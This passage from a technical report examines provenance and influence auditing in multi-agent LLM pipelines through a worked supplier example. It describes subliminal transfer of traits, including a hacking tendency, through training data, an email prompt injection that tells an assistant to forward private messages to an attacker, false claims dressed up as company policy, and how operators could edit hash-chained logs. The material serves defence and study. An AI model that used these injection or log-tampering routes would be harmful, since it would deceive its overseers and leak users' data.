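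Ordinary prose can carry a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from faithful paraphrases of existing text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result with a preference for tigers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to more serious traits, including a tendency to hack in an agent task, but finds that it depends on the precise setup.

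A filter that searches the training text for the trait can miss all of this, but other methods can work. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that identifies and prevents such transfers without making the student worse at its intended task. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced the training data and testing that model directly.

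The retailer's agents do not train on one another's messages during a run, so subliminal learning would matter only if someone had trained one of them on another model's output. Unrelated text in messages may have a similar effect without training, but there is less evidence for this. Weckbecker and colleagues found that a deliberately biased first agent could pass a preference along a chain of six small models. The effect weakened at each step but was still measurable at the end.

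Irrelevant wording in a single prompt can also change a model's answer. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) placed a six-sentence story before an unrelated ethical question and rephrased the story's sentences without changing their meaning. A Qwen model's answer went from "no" with 94% probability to "yes" with 99.93% probability, a shift of about 10 in log-odds, or 1.7 per sentence. The researchers had measured the effects of many phrasings and combined those that pushed the answer in the same direction. Such effects would probably often cancel out in ordinary text, but an auditor who read the story would have no reason to connect it with the answer.

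### A detector of influence is not a detector of harm

Even a detector that recognized every case in which an upstream message changed a decision would not show which changes were harmful. Ten complaints about a supplier may be a fair sample of twelve comments or a very unfair sample of five thousand. If the Reader passes on the same ten complaints in both cases, the Analyst can write the same summary and the Decider can change its answer by the same amount. That change improves the decision in the first case and probably makes it worse in the second.

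Harmful cases are also likely to be a small minority in a pipeline that works reasonably well. Suppose upstream messages change 1,000 decisions, of which 20 become worse and 980 become better or remain acceptable. The table compares three detectors. The first has the error rates of the whole-sequence inspection in *VisualMontage*, the second is a hypothetical detector that is much more accurate, and the third flags every influence.

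| Detector | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Share of alarms that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 21.43%, wrongly flags 9.52% | 4 of 20 | 93 of 980 | 4% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 27% |
| Flags every influence | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 2% |

A person using the first detector would have to review about 98 decisions to find four harmful ones, and would miss the other 16 harmful decisions. The second detector would be much better, but nearly three-quarters of its alarms would still be false. The third would detect influence perfectly, but a decision it flagged would be no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random from the 1,000.

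If the retailer blocked every message the second detector flagged, it would prevent 18 harmful changes but lose up to 49 useful ones. To tell the harmful changes from the useful ones, a reviewer would need information from outside the message, such as how many comments the Reader could have opened and how it chose the ten it passed on.

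## What do agent logs record, and how is provenance built from them?

A log can show how many comments the Reader could have opened and how it chose the ones it passed on, if the software recorded those details. Tracing software usually stores a run as a set of spans, each of which records one timed operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. All spans from one run share a trace ID. Each span also has its own ID and the ID of its parent, the operation that started it.

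### One run, span by span

Suppose the retailer logs a run in which the Decider answers "do not renew".

| Span | Parent | Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Run the pipeline | Supplier's name | Decision |
| 2 | 1 | Start the Reader | Supplier's name | Notes |
| 3 | 2 | Reader searches for comments | "Lowest rating first, at most 40" | 40 of 212 comments |
| 4 | 2 | Reader calls its model | Instructions, 40 comments | Notes |
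| 5 | 1 | Start the Analyst | Notes | Summary |
| 6 | 5 | Analyst calls its model | Instructions, notes | Summary |
| 7 | 1 | Start the Decider | Summary | Decision |
| 8 | 7 | Decider opens the contract file | File name | Contract file |
| 9 | 7 | Decider calls its model | Instructions, summary, contract file | "Do not renew", 0.9 |

The table leaves out the extra model calls in which the Reader and the Decider would normally ask for a tool.

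Span 3 is the most revealing because its search request shows that the sample was one-sided, even though the 40 comments, the notes and the summary could all look fine. If the search tool had not reported the total, the log would contain the 40 comments and no sign of the other 172.

### Inside one record

Here is a shortened record of span 9, with invented values.

```
trace_id                     7f3a
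span_id                      9
parent_span_id               7
start_time                   2026-11-12 09:14:31
end_time                     2026-11-12 09:14:35
gen_ai.operation.name        chat
gen_ai.provider.name         example-provider
gen_ai.agent.name            Decider
gen_ai.agent.version         1.4.0
gen_ai.request.model         example-model
gen_ai.response.model        example-model-2026-10-01
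gen_ai.request.temperature   0.7
gen_ai.request.seed          100
gen_ai.system_instructions   [the Decider's instructions]
gen_ai.input.messages        [the summary, the contract file]
gen_ai.output.messages       [do not renew, 0.9]
```

The names that begin with "gen_ai" come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, because a general name such as "gpt-4" can refer to a particular dated version. An auditor who wants to repeat the step needs the dated version. The temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Reusing the seed makes the same answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The provider's name can also be misleading, because some services accept requests in OpenAI's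 format and relay them to another company's model.

The last three fields, the instructions, input and output, matter most for tracing influence, but OpenTelemetry makes them opt-in, so logging software leaves them out unless someone turns them on. OpenTelemetry requires the operation and the provider, and recommends recording the temperature and the model that answered. It warns that the messages are likely to contain personal information. Logging software may also let users filter or shorten the messages.

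Without those fields, the record would show that the Decider called a certain model at 09:14, but not that it had read the word "persistent" or answered "do not renew". A company that cannot keep the text could store a hash, a short code calculated from it. Changing even a comma would produce a different hash, so an auditor with a copy of the summary could check whether the Decider received exactly that text. The hash would not reveal the text to anyone without a copy.

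### Connecting one agent's steps to another's

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names the operation that starts an agent "invoke_agent" and the one that calls a tool "execute_tool". In the supplier's run, spans 2, 5 and 7 are "invoke_agent" operations, and spans 3 and 8 are "execute_tool" operations. The conventions also distinguish agents that run in the same program from those on a remote service.

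Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises that whoever calls an agent should record the "invoke_agent" span, and the called agent should record its own model and tool calls under its own name. If the name is missing, Honeycomb displays the agent as "Unknown".

If the Analyst runs on another company's server, the retailer's software has to send the trace ID and the calling span's ID along with the notes. If the other server ignores the IDs, the Analyst's steps end up in a separate trace, which the retailer may not be able to see.

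A parent link shows which operation started another, but not where the second operation's information came from. In the supplier's run, the pipeline software started all three agents, so spans 2, 5 and 7 all have span 1 as their parent. The parent links alone don't show whether the agents worked independently. The handoff from the Reader to the Analyst is visible only in the content, where the notes in span 4's output reappear in span 6's input.

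Software can match the two texts if the log contains both in full. A more reliable method is to give every message an ID and record which IDs each step received. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* used this kind of exposure log for posts.

### Unfinished conventions and uneven defaults

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are not final. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in each of the five releases from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field, version 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents, and version 1.41 added one for starting a whole workflow. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. As of 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

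Logging software that follows version 1.36 or earlier of OpenTelemetry's conventions should keep using the old names unless its user asks for the new ones. Two systems that follow OpenTelemetry can therefore store the same fact under different names, so an auditor has to match the names before comparing their logs.

Agent frameworks also differ in what they record. Wang and colleagues' survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* classifies AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, as producing a log of messages. ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, logs both. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can emit OpenTelemetry data, and Honeycomb lists the conversation ID, requested model and tool name among the fields in that data. Those fields identify a step but don't contain the text the model read. An engineer should therefore run the pipeline once and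 check whether the log contains the Decider's exact input.

Even a full trace may not explain why the Reader asked for the lowest-rated comments first. Perhaps an employee wrote that rule into its instructions and a manager approved it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that an audit trail should include such human decisions as well as technical events.

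Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model the customer used, which prompt templates and sampling settings were active, and who approved the deployment and any emergency changes. They observe that companies often have this information scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. For the supplier, an audit trail would connect the run to a particular version of the Reader's instructions and to the person who approved it.

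### The W3C model of provenance

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for the web, has a general model for connecting a result to its sources. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) uses three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a message.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent.

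An agent in this model can be a person, an organization or a piece of software. The retailer and the manager who approved the Reader's instructions are both agents. The model connects the three types with seven core relations.

| PROV relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Used | The summarizing step used the notes |
| WasGeneratedBy | The summary came out of the summarizing step |
| WasInformedBy | The summarizing step used something that the note-taking step produced |
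| WasDerivedFrom | The summary is a condensed version of the notes |
| WasAssociatedWith | The Analyst was responsible for the summarizing step |
| WasAttributedTo | The summary is the Analyst's work |
| ActedOnBehalfOf | The Analyst worked for the retailer |

In the last case, the retailer keeps some responsibility for what the Analyst did. Derivation requires that one entity affected another, not just that the first was used and the second was produced. W3C does not specify how to establish that effect.

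PROV is stable, unlike OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. It has been a W3C Recommendation, meaning a finished standard, since 30 April 2013. But it is a general model, so engineers have to add the details that matter for language models, such as prompts and temperatures.

### The supplier's provenance graph

To build a graph from the log, software has to split each record into its parts. Span 9 combines an event (the model call) with several texts (the instructions, the summary, the contract file and the decision). Wang and colleagues use a test to separate them. Something with content that a person can compare with other content is an evidence unit, which corresponds to an entity in PROV. An occurrence with a start time, an end time and someone who carried it out is an execution unit, which corresponds to an activity.

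In the graph below, square brackets mark the activities.

```
[search] → 40 comments → [take notes] → notes → [summarize] → summary ─┐

├→ [decide] → "do not renew"

[open file] → contract file ────┘
```

These arrows follow the flow of information, while PROV's relations point the other way, from a result to its source. The diagram leaves out the instructions that each model call also used.

An auditor working backwards from the decision finds the summary and the contract file, then the notes behind the summary, then the 40 comments behind the notes and the search that selected those comments. If several agents had made the same report, the auditor could also see from the graph whether they all relied on the same notes.

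The graph does not extend beyond the logged system. If a rival company had paid for the complaints, the graph would still begin with the search that found them.

An agent's long-term memory can create a similar gap between runs. Suppose the Reader stores the note "quality is declining" in March and the Decider retrieves it in November. The November trace starts with the stored note and omits the comments behind it. Wang and colleagues recommend storing each memory with its source, author, date and later changes. None of the memory systems they reviewed fully handled conflicts between memories or fully checked memories against evidence.

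### Nine relations

PROV's relations describe how people and software produced something, but not whether a text justifies a conclusion. Wang and colleagues therefore keep some of these relations, strengthen others and add two, Support and Contradict, for a total of nine.

| Relation | Meaning | Example | How someone can establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The software gave an item to a step | The Decider's model call received the summary | From the log |
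| Generate | A step produced an item | The Analyst's model call produced the summary | From the log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | A corrected summary overwrote the first | From the log or by later judgement |
| Trigger | An item or step caused another step to happen | An error message made the Decider open the file again | From the log or by later testing |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an item or earlier step | The Decider would have answered "renew" without the summary | By later testing |
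| Derive | An item's content is a transformation of another's | The summary condenses the notes | By later judgement or from the agent's own statement |
| Support | An item's content justifies a claim or a step | The delivery record justifies "often late" | By later judgement or from the agent's own statement |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | The summary has "never late" but the delivery record lists late shipments | By later judgement or from the agent's own statement |
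| Invalidate | A newer item makes an older one unusable as a reason | A corrected delivery record removes the basis for "often late" | By later judgement or from the agent's own statement |

Use, Generate, Update, Trigger and Depend-on describe what happened in the run. Derive describes where some content came from. Support, Contradict and Invalidate compare contents.

Trigger and Depend-on both concern causes, but Trigger is about whether a step happened, while Depend-on is about how it went. Timestamps show that the Analyst ran after the Reader, but that order alone is not a link, because one step can follow another without being related to it.

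Judging support also requires a standard that the log cannot provide. If 3 of 60 deliveries were late, one reviewer might accept "often late" and another might not, so they would draw different graphs of the same run. Wang and colleagues therefore want reviewers to agree in advance on how strong a justification has to be, and to report how often they agree.

### Recorded, declared and inferred links

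The framework records each link's origin, meaning how it got into the graph. An instrumented link comes directly from the software that runs the agents. A declared link comes from an agent's own statement. An inferred link comes from a later judgement or test by a person or a model.

If the Decider writes that the contract file justifies its refusal, the graph gains a declared Support link from the file to the decision. If a reviewer compares the two and agrees, the graph gains a second, inferred Support link. Keeping both links prevents anyone from mistaking the agent's statement for an independent check. Wang and colleagues call it a citation error if the reviewer disagrees, and an attribution gap if the reviewer finds support in a document that the Decider didn't cite.

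A link taken from a model's written reasoning also counts as declared. That seems sensible, because few of the reasons in the Taiwanese recall experiment restated anything from the comments.

Combining instrumented and inferred links in one accuracy figure can make a graph look more reliable than it is. Suppose a graph has 16 instrumented links, all correct, and 4 inferred Support links, of which 2 are wrong. Overall, 90% of the links are correct, but only 50% of the links showing what supports the decision are correct. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the two figures separately.

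Even if the retailer recorded every token instead of every step, it would still have no Depend-on links and no independent judgement of support. Wang and colleagues would prioritise the ability to rerun steps and a clear procedure for judging support over more detailed logging.

### Two views of the same run

The complete graph is the process view of a run. Wang and colleagues derive a support view from it by keeping only the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive links. They add a "candidate" link between an item and a claim if content from the item could have reached the claim but nobody has judged whether the item supports it.

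For the supplier, suppose a reviewer has judged only that the contract file supports the refusal.

| Link | In the support view? |
|---|---|
| The notes derive from the comments | Kept |
| The summary derives from the notes | Kept |
| The contract file supports the decision | Kept |
| The Decider's model call used the summary | Dropped |
| The Decider's model call depended on the summary | Dropped |
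| The comments, notes and summary may each have contributed to the decision | Added as three candidate links |

In the survey's own worked example, the support view keeps 7 of 20 links, drops 13 and adds 4 candidates.

Different runs can therefore share one support view. Suppose the retailer has two runs with the same comments, notes, summary and decision, but different models for the Decider. Tests show that without the summary, the first Decider would have renewed the contract, while the second would still have refused because of the price. Only the first run has a Depend-on link from the decision step to the summary. The support view omits that link, so it is the same for both runs.

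The support view would also stay the same if the Decider opened the contract file before receiving the summary, or if another agent wrote an identical summary. This view is enough for an auditor to judge whether the evidence justified the refusal, but determining whether the comments caused the refusal requires the process view, with any Depend-on links that tests have established.

### What existing systems and benchmarks cover

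Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that few of the systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims, finding faults and blocking unsafe actions. The descriptions of these systems also rarely mention protecting the log against later changes. The team collected the works by starting from 15 works and following citations in both directions, so the selection depends on those starting points. Nobody outside the team checked the ratings.

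None of the 25 benchmarks in their catalogue evaluates the whole chain from evidence and tool results, through memory and intermediate claims, to final answers, actions and repairs. The seven on retrieving and citing documents assess whether answers have support, but include no tool calls or memory. The nine on security include tool calls and attacks, but none fully labels the evidence behind each claim. The two on memory test whether an agent remembers something, not whether anyone can trace the memory to its source.

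A group of benchmarks earned the top rating for the links themselves if at least one member had correct answers for three or more of the nine relations. No group met this generous standard. No benchmark scored how well a system repairs the effects of an error.

There is a deeper obstacle to measuring how accurate a provenance graph is, since one run can have several defensible graphs. Reviewers might disagree, for example, about whether the Decider depended on a page that it received but didn't need. Wang and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this:

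- accept any graph from a set that fits agreed rules;
- score links one by one, giving more weight to those that more reviewers drew;
- compare each graph with the smallest one that still explains the output.

Checking the timing is easier because it doesn't require an agreed answer. Software can search the graph for impossible or suspicious sequences, such as an agent using a memory after newer evidence had invalidated it.

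### What a complete log settles

If the log contains the full text of every input and output, an auditor can establish what each agent saw, when it saw it, and what it then produced. In the supplier's run, the Decider received the summary at 09:14 but never saw the comments. If the Reader noted complaints "in March and April" and the Analyst called them "persistent" in the summary, the Analyst introduced that word. An auditor can't tell from this comparison alone whether the word changed the Decider's answer.

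A complete log can also rule out some influences. In W3C's model, an entity cannot affect an activity before the activity begins to use it, so a comment that a customer posted at 10:00 cannot have influenced the 09:14 decision. The text of the 172 comments that the search left out could not have reached the Decider in this run either, although leaving them out may well have changed its answer.

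## Does a recorded path from a source to a decision prove influence?

In the supplier's provenance graph, a path runs from the 40 comments through the notes and the summary to "do not renew". Software can follow such paths during a run by attaching a trust label to every piece of data, a method called information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a user's emails and sends the summary to a manager. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward private messages to an attacker. Once that email is in the assistant's context, the software blocks the assistant from sending anything to an outside address.

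This rule depends on where the text came from, so it works even if the text looks harmless. With suitable rules, the researchers' system, FIDES, stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. An auditor might hope to use the same labels to find out what influenced a decision.

### How trust labels spread

Suppose each piece of data has a trust level t, with 0 for untrusted and 1 for trusted. An output gets the lowest level among its inputs:

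t(output) = min(t(input 1), t(input 2), …, t(input n)).

The retailer trusts its own instructions and the contract file, but anyone can post a comment.

| Step | Trusted inputs | Untrusted inputs | Label of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader takes notes | Instructions | Comments | Untrusted |
| Analyst summarizes | Instructions | Notes | Untrusted |
| Decider answers | Instructions, contract file | Summary | Untrusted |

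A single page of public comments is enough to mark all three outputs as untrusted, even if every other page came from verified customers. In the system *APPA* (2026) describes, a whole run's label can only fall as the run takes in more data.

A step's trust label can also be lowered because of what caused the step to run. Suppose the retailer's software asks another supplier for a quote whenever the Decider answers "do not renew". The request contains only a trusted product list, but the software sends it because of an untrusted decision. The system in *SPA* (2026) therefore counts whatever caused a step to run as one of that step's inputs. A graph that tracked only the text passed between steps would miss this connection.

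### Why the labels are coarse

Everything in a language model's context can affect everything it writes. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), nobody has found a precise way to pass labels through a language model, so software has to assume that an output carries the labels of all its inputs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls this assumption a conservative over-approximation and warns that an agent's label can quickly become too restrictive.

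In the 100 supplier runs with comments, every decision would be labeled untrusted, although the comments may have changed as few as 20 of them. A refusal caused by the comments would get the same label as one that would have happened because of the price alone. The label shows which inputs could have affected the decision, but not which ones did or by how much.

Use links and Depend-on links differ in the same way in the graph by Wang and colleagues. A step that receives ten search results gets ten Use links, even if removing nine of the results would change nothing.

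Costa and colleagues reduce the spread of low labels by hiding untrusted text from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, reads the hidden text and returns an answer in a fixed format. The software can then treat that answer as trusted for a particular purpose. This is sensible protection against hidden instructions, because a plain "yes" cannot contain one. But if the question was whether complaints had risen this year, the "yes" could still make the Decider more likely to drop the supplier. The comments would then have influenced a decision labelled "trusted".

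*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes finer labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. These estimates don't measure influence, because a summary could repeat almost every comment without changing the decision, and one word from one comment could reverse it. Costa and colleagues mention methods that keep only the labels of influential messages, but those methods need a way to measure influence before assigning labels.

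### Why proven links may not add up

Testing every link on a path would still not prove that the first item influenced the last. For example, an auditor might rerun the supplier's pipeline once without the harshest comments, and once with all the comments but without the summary.

| What the auditor removes | Summary | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Persistent complaints" | Do not renew |
| The harshest comments | "Scattered complaints" | Do not renew |
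| The summary | None | Renew |

The summary depended on the harshest comments, and the decision depended on the summary. But the decision did not depend on the harshest comments, because the Decider would have refused after reading either version of the summary. Wang and colleagues therefore treat dependence as something that doesn't generally carry over from one link to the next. Derivation does carry over, so the auditor can still say that the summary's content came from the comments.

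### When agents rewrite the labels

FIDES keeps its labels outside the model, where it cannot change them. But a label on the whole summary doesn't show which sentences came from a verified customer. The agents have to pass on that detail themselves, and they may lose or alter it.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested what happens to unsupported claims as agents pass them along. They used claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted, taken from the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Each claim passed through five agents, and each agent had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next, although none received new evidence. In one condition, the agents passed on only text. In the other, they passed on a structured record of the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history.

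An agent preserved the provenance if its output passed five checks:

1. It was in the required format and contained a claim.
2. The support status matched the one the agent had received.
3. The source was the same.
4. The evidence was still there.
5. The history and the count of handoffs were right for that stage.

The table gives the results for a chain of five small open models. "Same meaning" compares each output with the original claim.

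| Stage and model | Same meaning, text only | Same meaning, with record | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qwen | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Gemma | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Llama | 79.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 4. Mistral | 41.6% | 95.8% | 64.6% |
| 5. Granite | 31.3% | 95.7% | 99.9% |

The 99.9% in the last row means that Granite nearly always preserved the record it received, not that almost every record survived the whole chain. Cao and Dou don't report what share of chains passed the checks at every stage, but it can't exceed Mistral's rate of 64.6%, and it must be at least 64.2% because the failures at all five stages add up to 35.8%. When a single model filled all five places, between 84.3% and 93.6% of outputs passed at each stage. By the same reasoning, between 52% and 84% of those chains passed at every stage.

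The record also seems to have kept the claims from changing, which is a large benefit if it holds for other tasks. In the first three stages of the mixed chain, the average distance in meaning from the original was 0.000. Part of the reason may be that a separate field for the claim encourages an agent to copy it. The Analyst couldn't just copy, because its job is to condense notes on 40 comments. Cao and Dou did not test which part of the record made the difference.

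Even a perfectly preserved record can be wrong. If the first agent named the wrong source and the other four copied it, all five could pass the checks. The framework's designers acknowledge that it doesn't verify or block claims.

### Grading sources by their record

The basic labels also treat every untrusted source alike, although some public pages are much more reliable than others. Raja would replace fixed labels with grades that each source earns. In this system, a "narrator" is anything that originates, changes or passes on a claim, such as a website, a text-extraction program or a specific model version. Audits grade each narrator as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. A narrator can have different grades in different subjects, and a new model version starts ungraded.

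A chain normally gets the grade of its weakest narrator, which is the minimum rule again. If part of the chain is missing, the claim can't rank above "weak", however good the recorded narrators are. Agreement from independent chains can raise a grade, within limits.

Raja's test with physics textbooks used 20,000 claims and simulated chains. The planted errors included changed digits, reversed signs and swapped names. Two extraction programs were designed to have error rates of 1% and 18%, and two processing models to have rates of 2% and 15%. The system had to infer their grades from audits of a sample.

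It graded three of the four programs correctly. It left the worst one, which had an 18% error rate, ungraded because the sample contained too few of that program's claims. An auditor could easily mistake "ungraded" for "no known problems".

The system quarantined all 4,057 claims whose chain included a rejected narrator, which was 29% of the test set. Most of them were probably sound. The rejected narrator was the model with the 15% error rate, so if errors occurred independently, the share of these claims with at least one error would be between

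1 − 0.85 × 0.99 = 16% and 1 − 0.85 × 0.82 = 30%,

depending on which extraction program had handled them. A bad source on the path was a good reason to check a claim, but not proof that the source had damaged it.

Raja's system also released only 4.8% of the claims in the main comparison, none of them corrupted. The main limit was a separate content check, which was inconclusive for most textbook prose. With so few claims released, the system could not be compared fairly with a simpler one that released more.

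### Capping what a source can change

A grade helps someone decide whether to use a claim. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, instead limits how far a claim can move an agent's stored beliefs. The agent's memory holds a probability for each possible answer and updates it with Bayes' rule. Each new claim has a reliability

r = min(provenance, content),

where "provenance" is the trust in the channel that delivered the claim and "content" is how confident its wording is. Confident wording therefore can't raise a claim above the trust in its channel.

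The cap matters because anyone can word a false claim confidently. When Singh phrased false claims with words such as "confirmed" and "verified", the software that rated wording scored them 0.96 on average, compared with 0.25 for hedged versions.

When there are two possible answers, a claim rated r multiplies the odds of the answer it favours by r / (1 − r). Suppose a comment describes the supplier's goods as "confirmed defective" and is rated 0.96 for its wording.

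| Trust in the channel | r | Effect on the odds of "defective" |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.96 | Multiplied by 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No change |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Divided by 4 |

At a trust of 0.2, repeating the claim only raises the memory's confidence that the claim is false. This fits Singh's simulation, in which an attacker sent up to 50 false claims against four trusted ones. The attack never succeeded through a channel with a trust of 0.2, whereas a memory that went by majority vote accepted the false claim once it had been sent ten times. The defence worked up to a trust of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

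Singh tested the defence under favourable conditions. Every channel had the correct trust level assigned in advance, and the tests were simulations plus a small demonstration with a coding assistant. The defence failed completely when a false claim arrived through a trusted tool and inherited that tool's trust level. Giving the claim the trust level of its original source stopped the attack again, but Singh leaves the source-tracking software to future work. The Analyst in the supplier's pipeline is the same kind of trusted intermediary. The retailer would have to carry the comments' low trust through to the summary, which would again mark the whole summary as untrusted.

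The cap blocks true claims too. When a correction was right but came through a channel with a trust of 0.3, the memory's accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%, and to 21% where many claims conflicted. Real customers who reported a real defect could likewise have their complaints counted against them.

### Do agents use source labels?

Singh's formula controls a number in a database, but a language model that reads "source: public comments" beside a claim can ignore the label. In Cao and Dou's experiment, agents usually copied the label, but they had no decision to make, so the results don't show whether they relied less on unsupported claims.

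In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested the effect of labeling notes with their author's name. In a two-agent game, each agent chooses an action, and one of its options is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by giving up a reward of its own, and it can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose the best safe action. Thirteen open-weight models each played 45 matched pairs of games, in which one game had names on the notes and the other did not.

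Ten of the models never succeeded in either version. With names visible, success fell by 22.2 percentage points for OLMo3.1-32B and by 15.6 for Qwen3-4B, but rose by 4.4 for SmolLM3-3B. Their average success rate fell from 19.3% to 8.1%. None of the individual effects remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the experiment was too small to show that names made no difference.

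The names carried little information because only the other agent could have discovered which of an agent's options was unsafe. A label that distinguishes an audited delivery record from an anonymous post would give the Decider a much better reason to treat two claims differently.

There is stronger evidence that agents respond to an apparent source. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, false claims reached the final result far more often when the researchers falsely presented them as company policy or as verified by an administrator. If agents can write source labels into their messages, those labels give them another way to influence agents downstream. The retailer's software would have to attach the labels itself and prevent agents from imitating them.

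### What an auditor can conclude

If the log contains a path from the comments to the decision, the comments could have influenced it. Showing that they did requires rerunning the system without them. Recorded paths are still useful for choosing what to test, and for listing the decisions to review if the comments turn out to be fake.

If a complete log contains no path from a source to a decision, the auditor can rule out that the source influenced the decision within that run. To be complete, the log must record why each step ran as well as the text it received. In the supplier's run, the ratings of the 172 comments that the search left out helped determine which 40 the Reader saw. A log that listed only those 40 would contain no path from the other 172 ratings to the decision, although one existed. Even a complete log doesn't cover what the models learned in training.

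If the log has gaps, a missing path proves much less. As Wang and colleagues put it, a missing link means that nobody has established a dependency, not that none exists. How much it proves depends on how often the software fails to record a link. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain document reached the Decider, and that it could only have done so through three handoffs. If the software records each handoff 90% of the time, a real path appears in full with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. After finding no complete path, the auditor should still give the document a

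0.271 / (0.271 + 1) = 21%

chance of having reached the Decider. If the software records 99% of handoffs, the chance falls to about 3%. Both figures assume that the gaps are accidental. Someone who wanted to hide the document's role would need to delete only one of the three records.

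## How can an auditor know that a log is complete and unaltered?

Deleting a single record can hide a document's role in a decision, so an auditor needs a way to detect deletions. Engineers can provide one by storing in each log entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if even a comma in the text changes.

### A chain of three entries

In the design by Ojewale and colleagues, each log entry stores the previous entry's hash, and its own hash covers both its content and that stored value. The first entry stores a fixed word instead. Here is the chain for the supplier's run, with invented four-character hashes in place of real ones, which usually have 64 characters.

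| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader's notes | GENESIS | a41c |
| 2 | Analyst's summary: "persistent complaints" | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | Decider's answer: "do not renew" | 7e09 | c3d2 |

If someone later changes "persistent" to "scattered" in entry 2, the hash of entry 2 becomes 52bf, but entry 3 still stores the original hash, 7e09. An auditor who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

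However, a person who controls the whole log can repair the chain by writing 52bf into entry 3 and recalculating that entry's hash, which becomes 98e1. All three entries then match again, and the only evidence of the change is the old final hash, c3d2, if someone else has kept it. The retailer could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. The auditor could then detect later changes to any entry already in the log, but not to entries that the retailer adds and alters before sending the next hash.

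Removing the end of a log is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain on their own. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, points out that a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. Its software can therefore check a log against a final hash and an entry count kept elsewhere.

A dishonest operator could also keep two chains and show them to different auditors. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a defence in which several independent witnesses sign each new final hash before anyone accepts it. The choice of outside party also matters. Amazon's CloudTrail adds hashes to cloud logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that CloudTrail users have to trust Amazon, which is a problem if Amazon is a party to a dispute.

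### What a signature proves

Unlike a hash, a digital signature can identify who wrote an entry, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the Analyst's software signs the summary, an auditor can establish that someone holding the Analyst's key signed exactly that text, though the key could have been stolen.

An attestation is a signed statement that something is true. A manager might attest that the retailer tested the Reader before using it. Some processors can also sign a hash of the software they have loaded, which lets an auditor check that the approved version was running.

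Signatures and hash chains can prove who wrote a record and that it has not changed since, but not that the record is true or that nothing was left out. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that signing a provenance graph does not correct mistakes in it, such as a reviewer's wrong judgment that a delivery record supports the claim "often late".

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks such as paying a $100 expense claim to demonstrate the problem. An agent can request the payment, but the payment tool first checks for valid signatures from people or systems with authority to approve it. The tool can't look up whether anyone really approved the expense.

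The researchers define the authority cut as the smallest number of signers who could get a false claim past the check. It is one if a single signature is enough, and two if the tool requires any two of three signers. In a test with a Llama model, no false claim passed when the number of compromised signers was below the cut, and every false claim passed when the number reached it. The test shows how the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often it fails in practice, because the researchers supplied the signatures and Llama was the only model that passed their pilot checks.

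Requiring more signers helps if they are independent. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least two of three are compromised is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%,

compared with 5% for a single signer. But if three honest agents all rely on the same misleading summary, all three may sign the same false claim.

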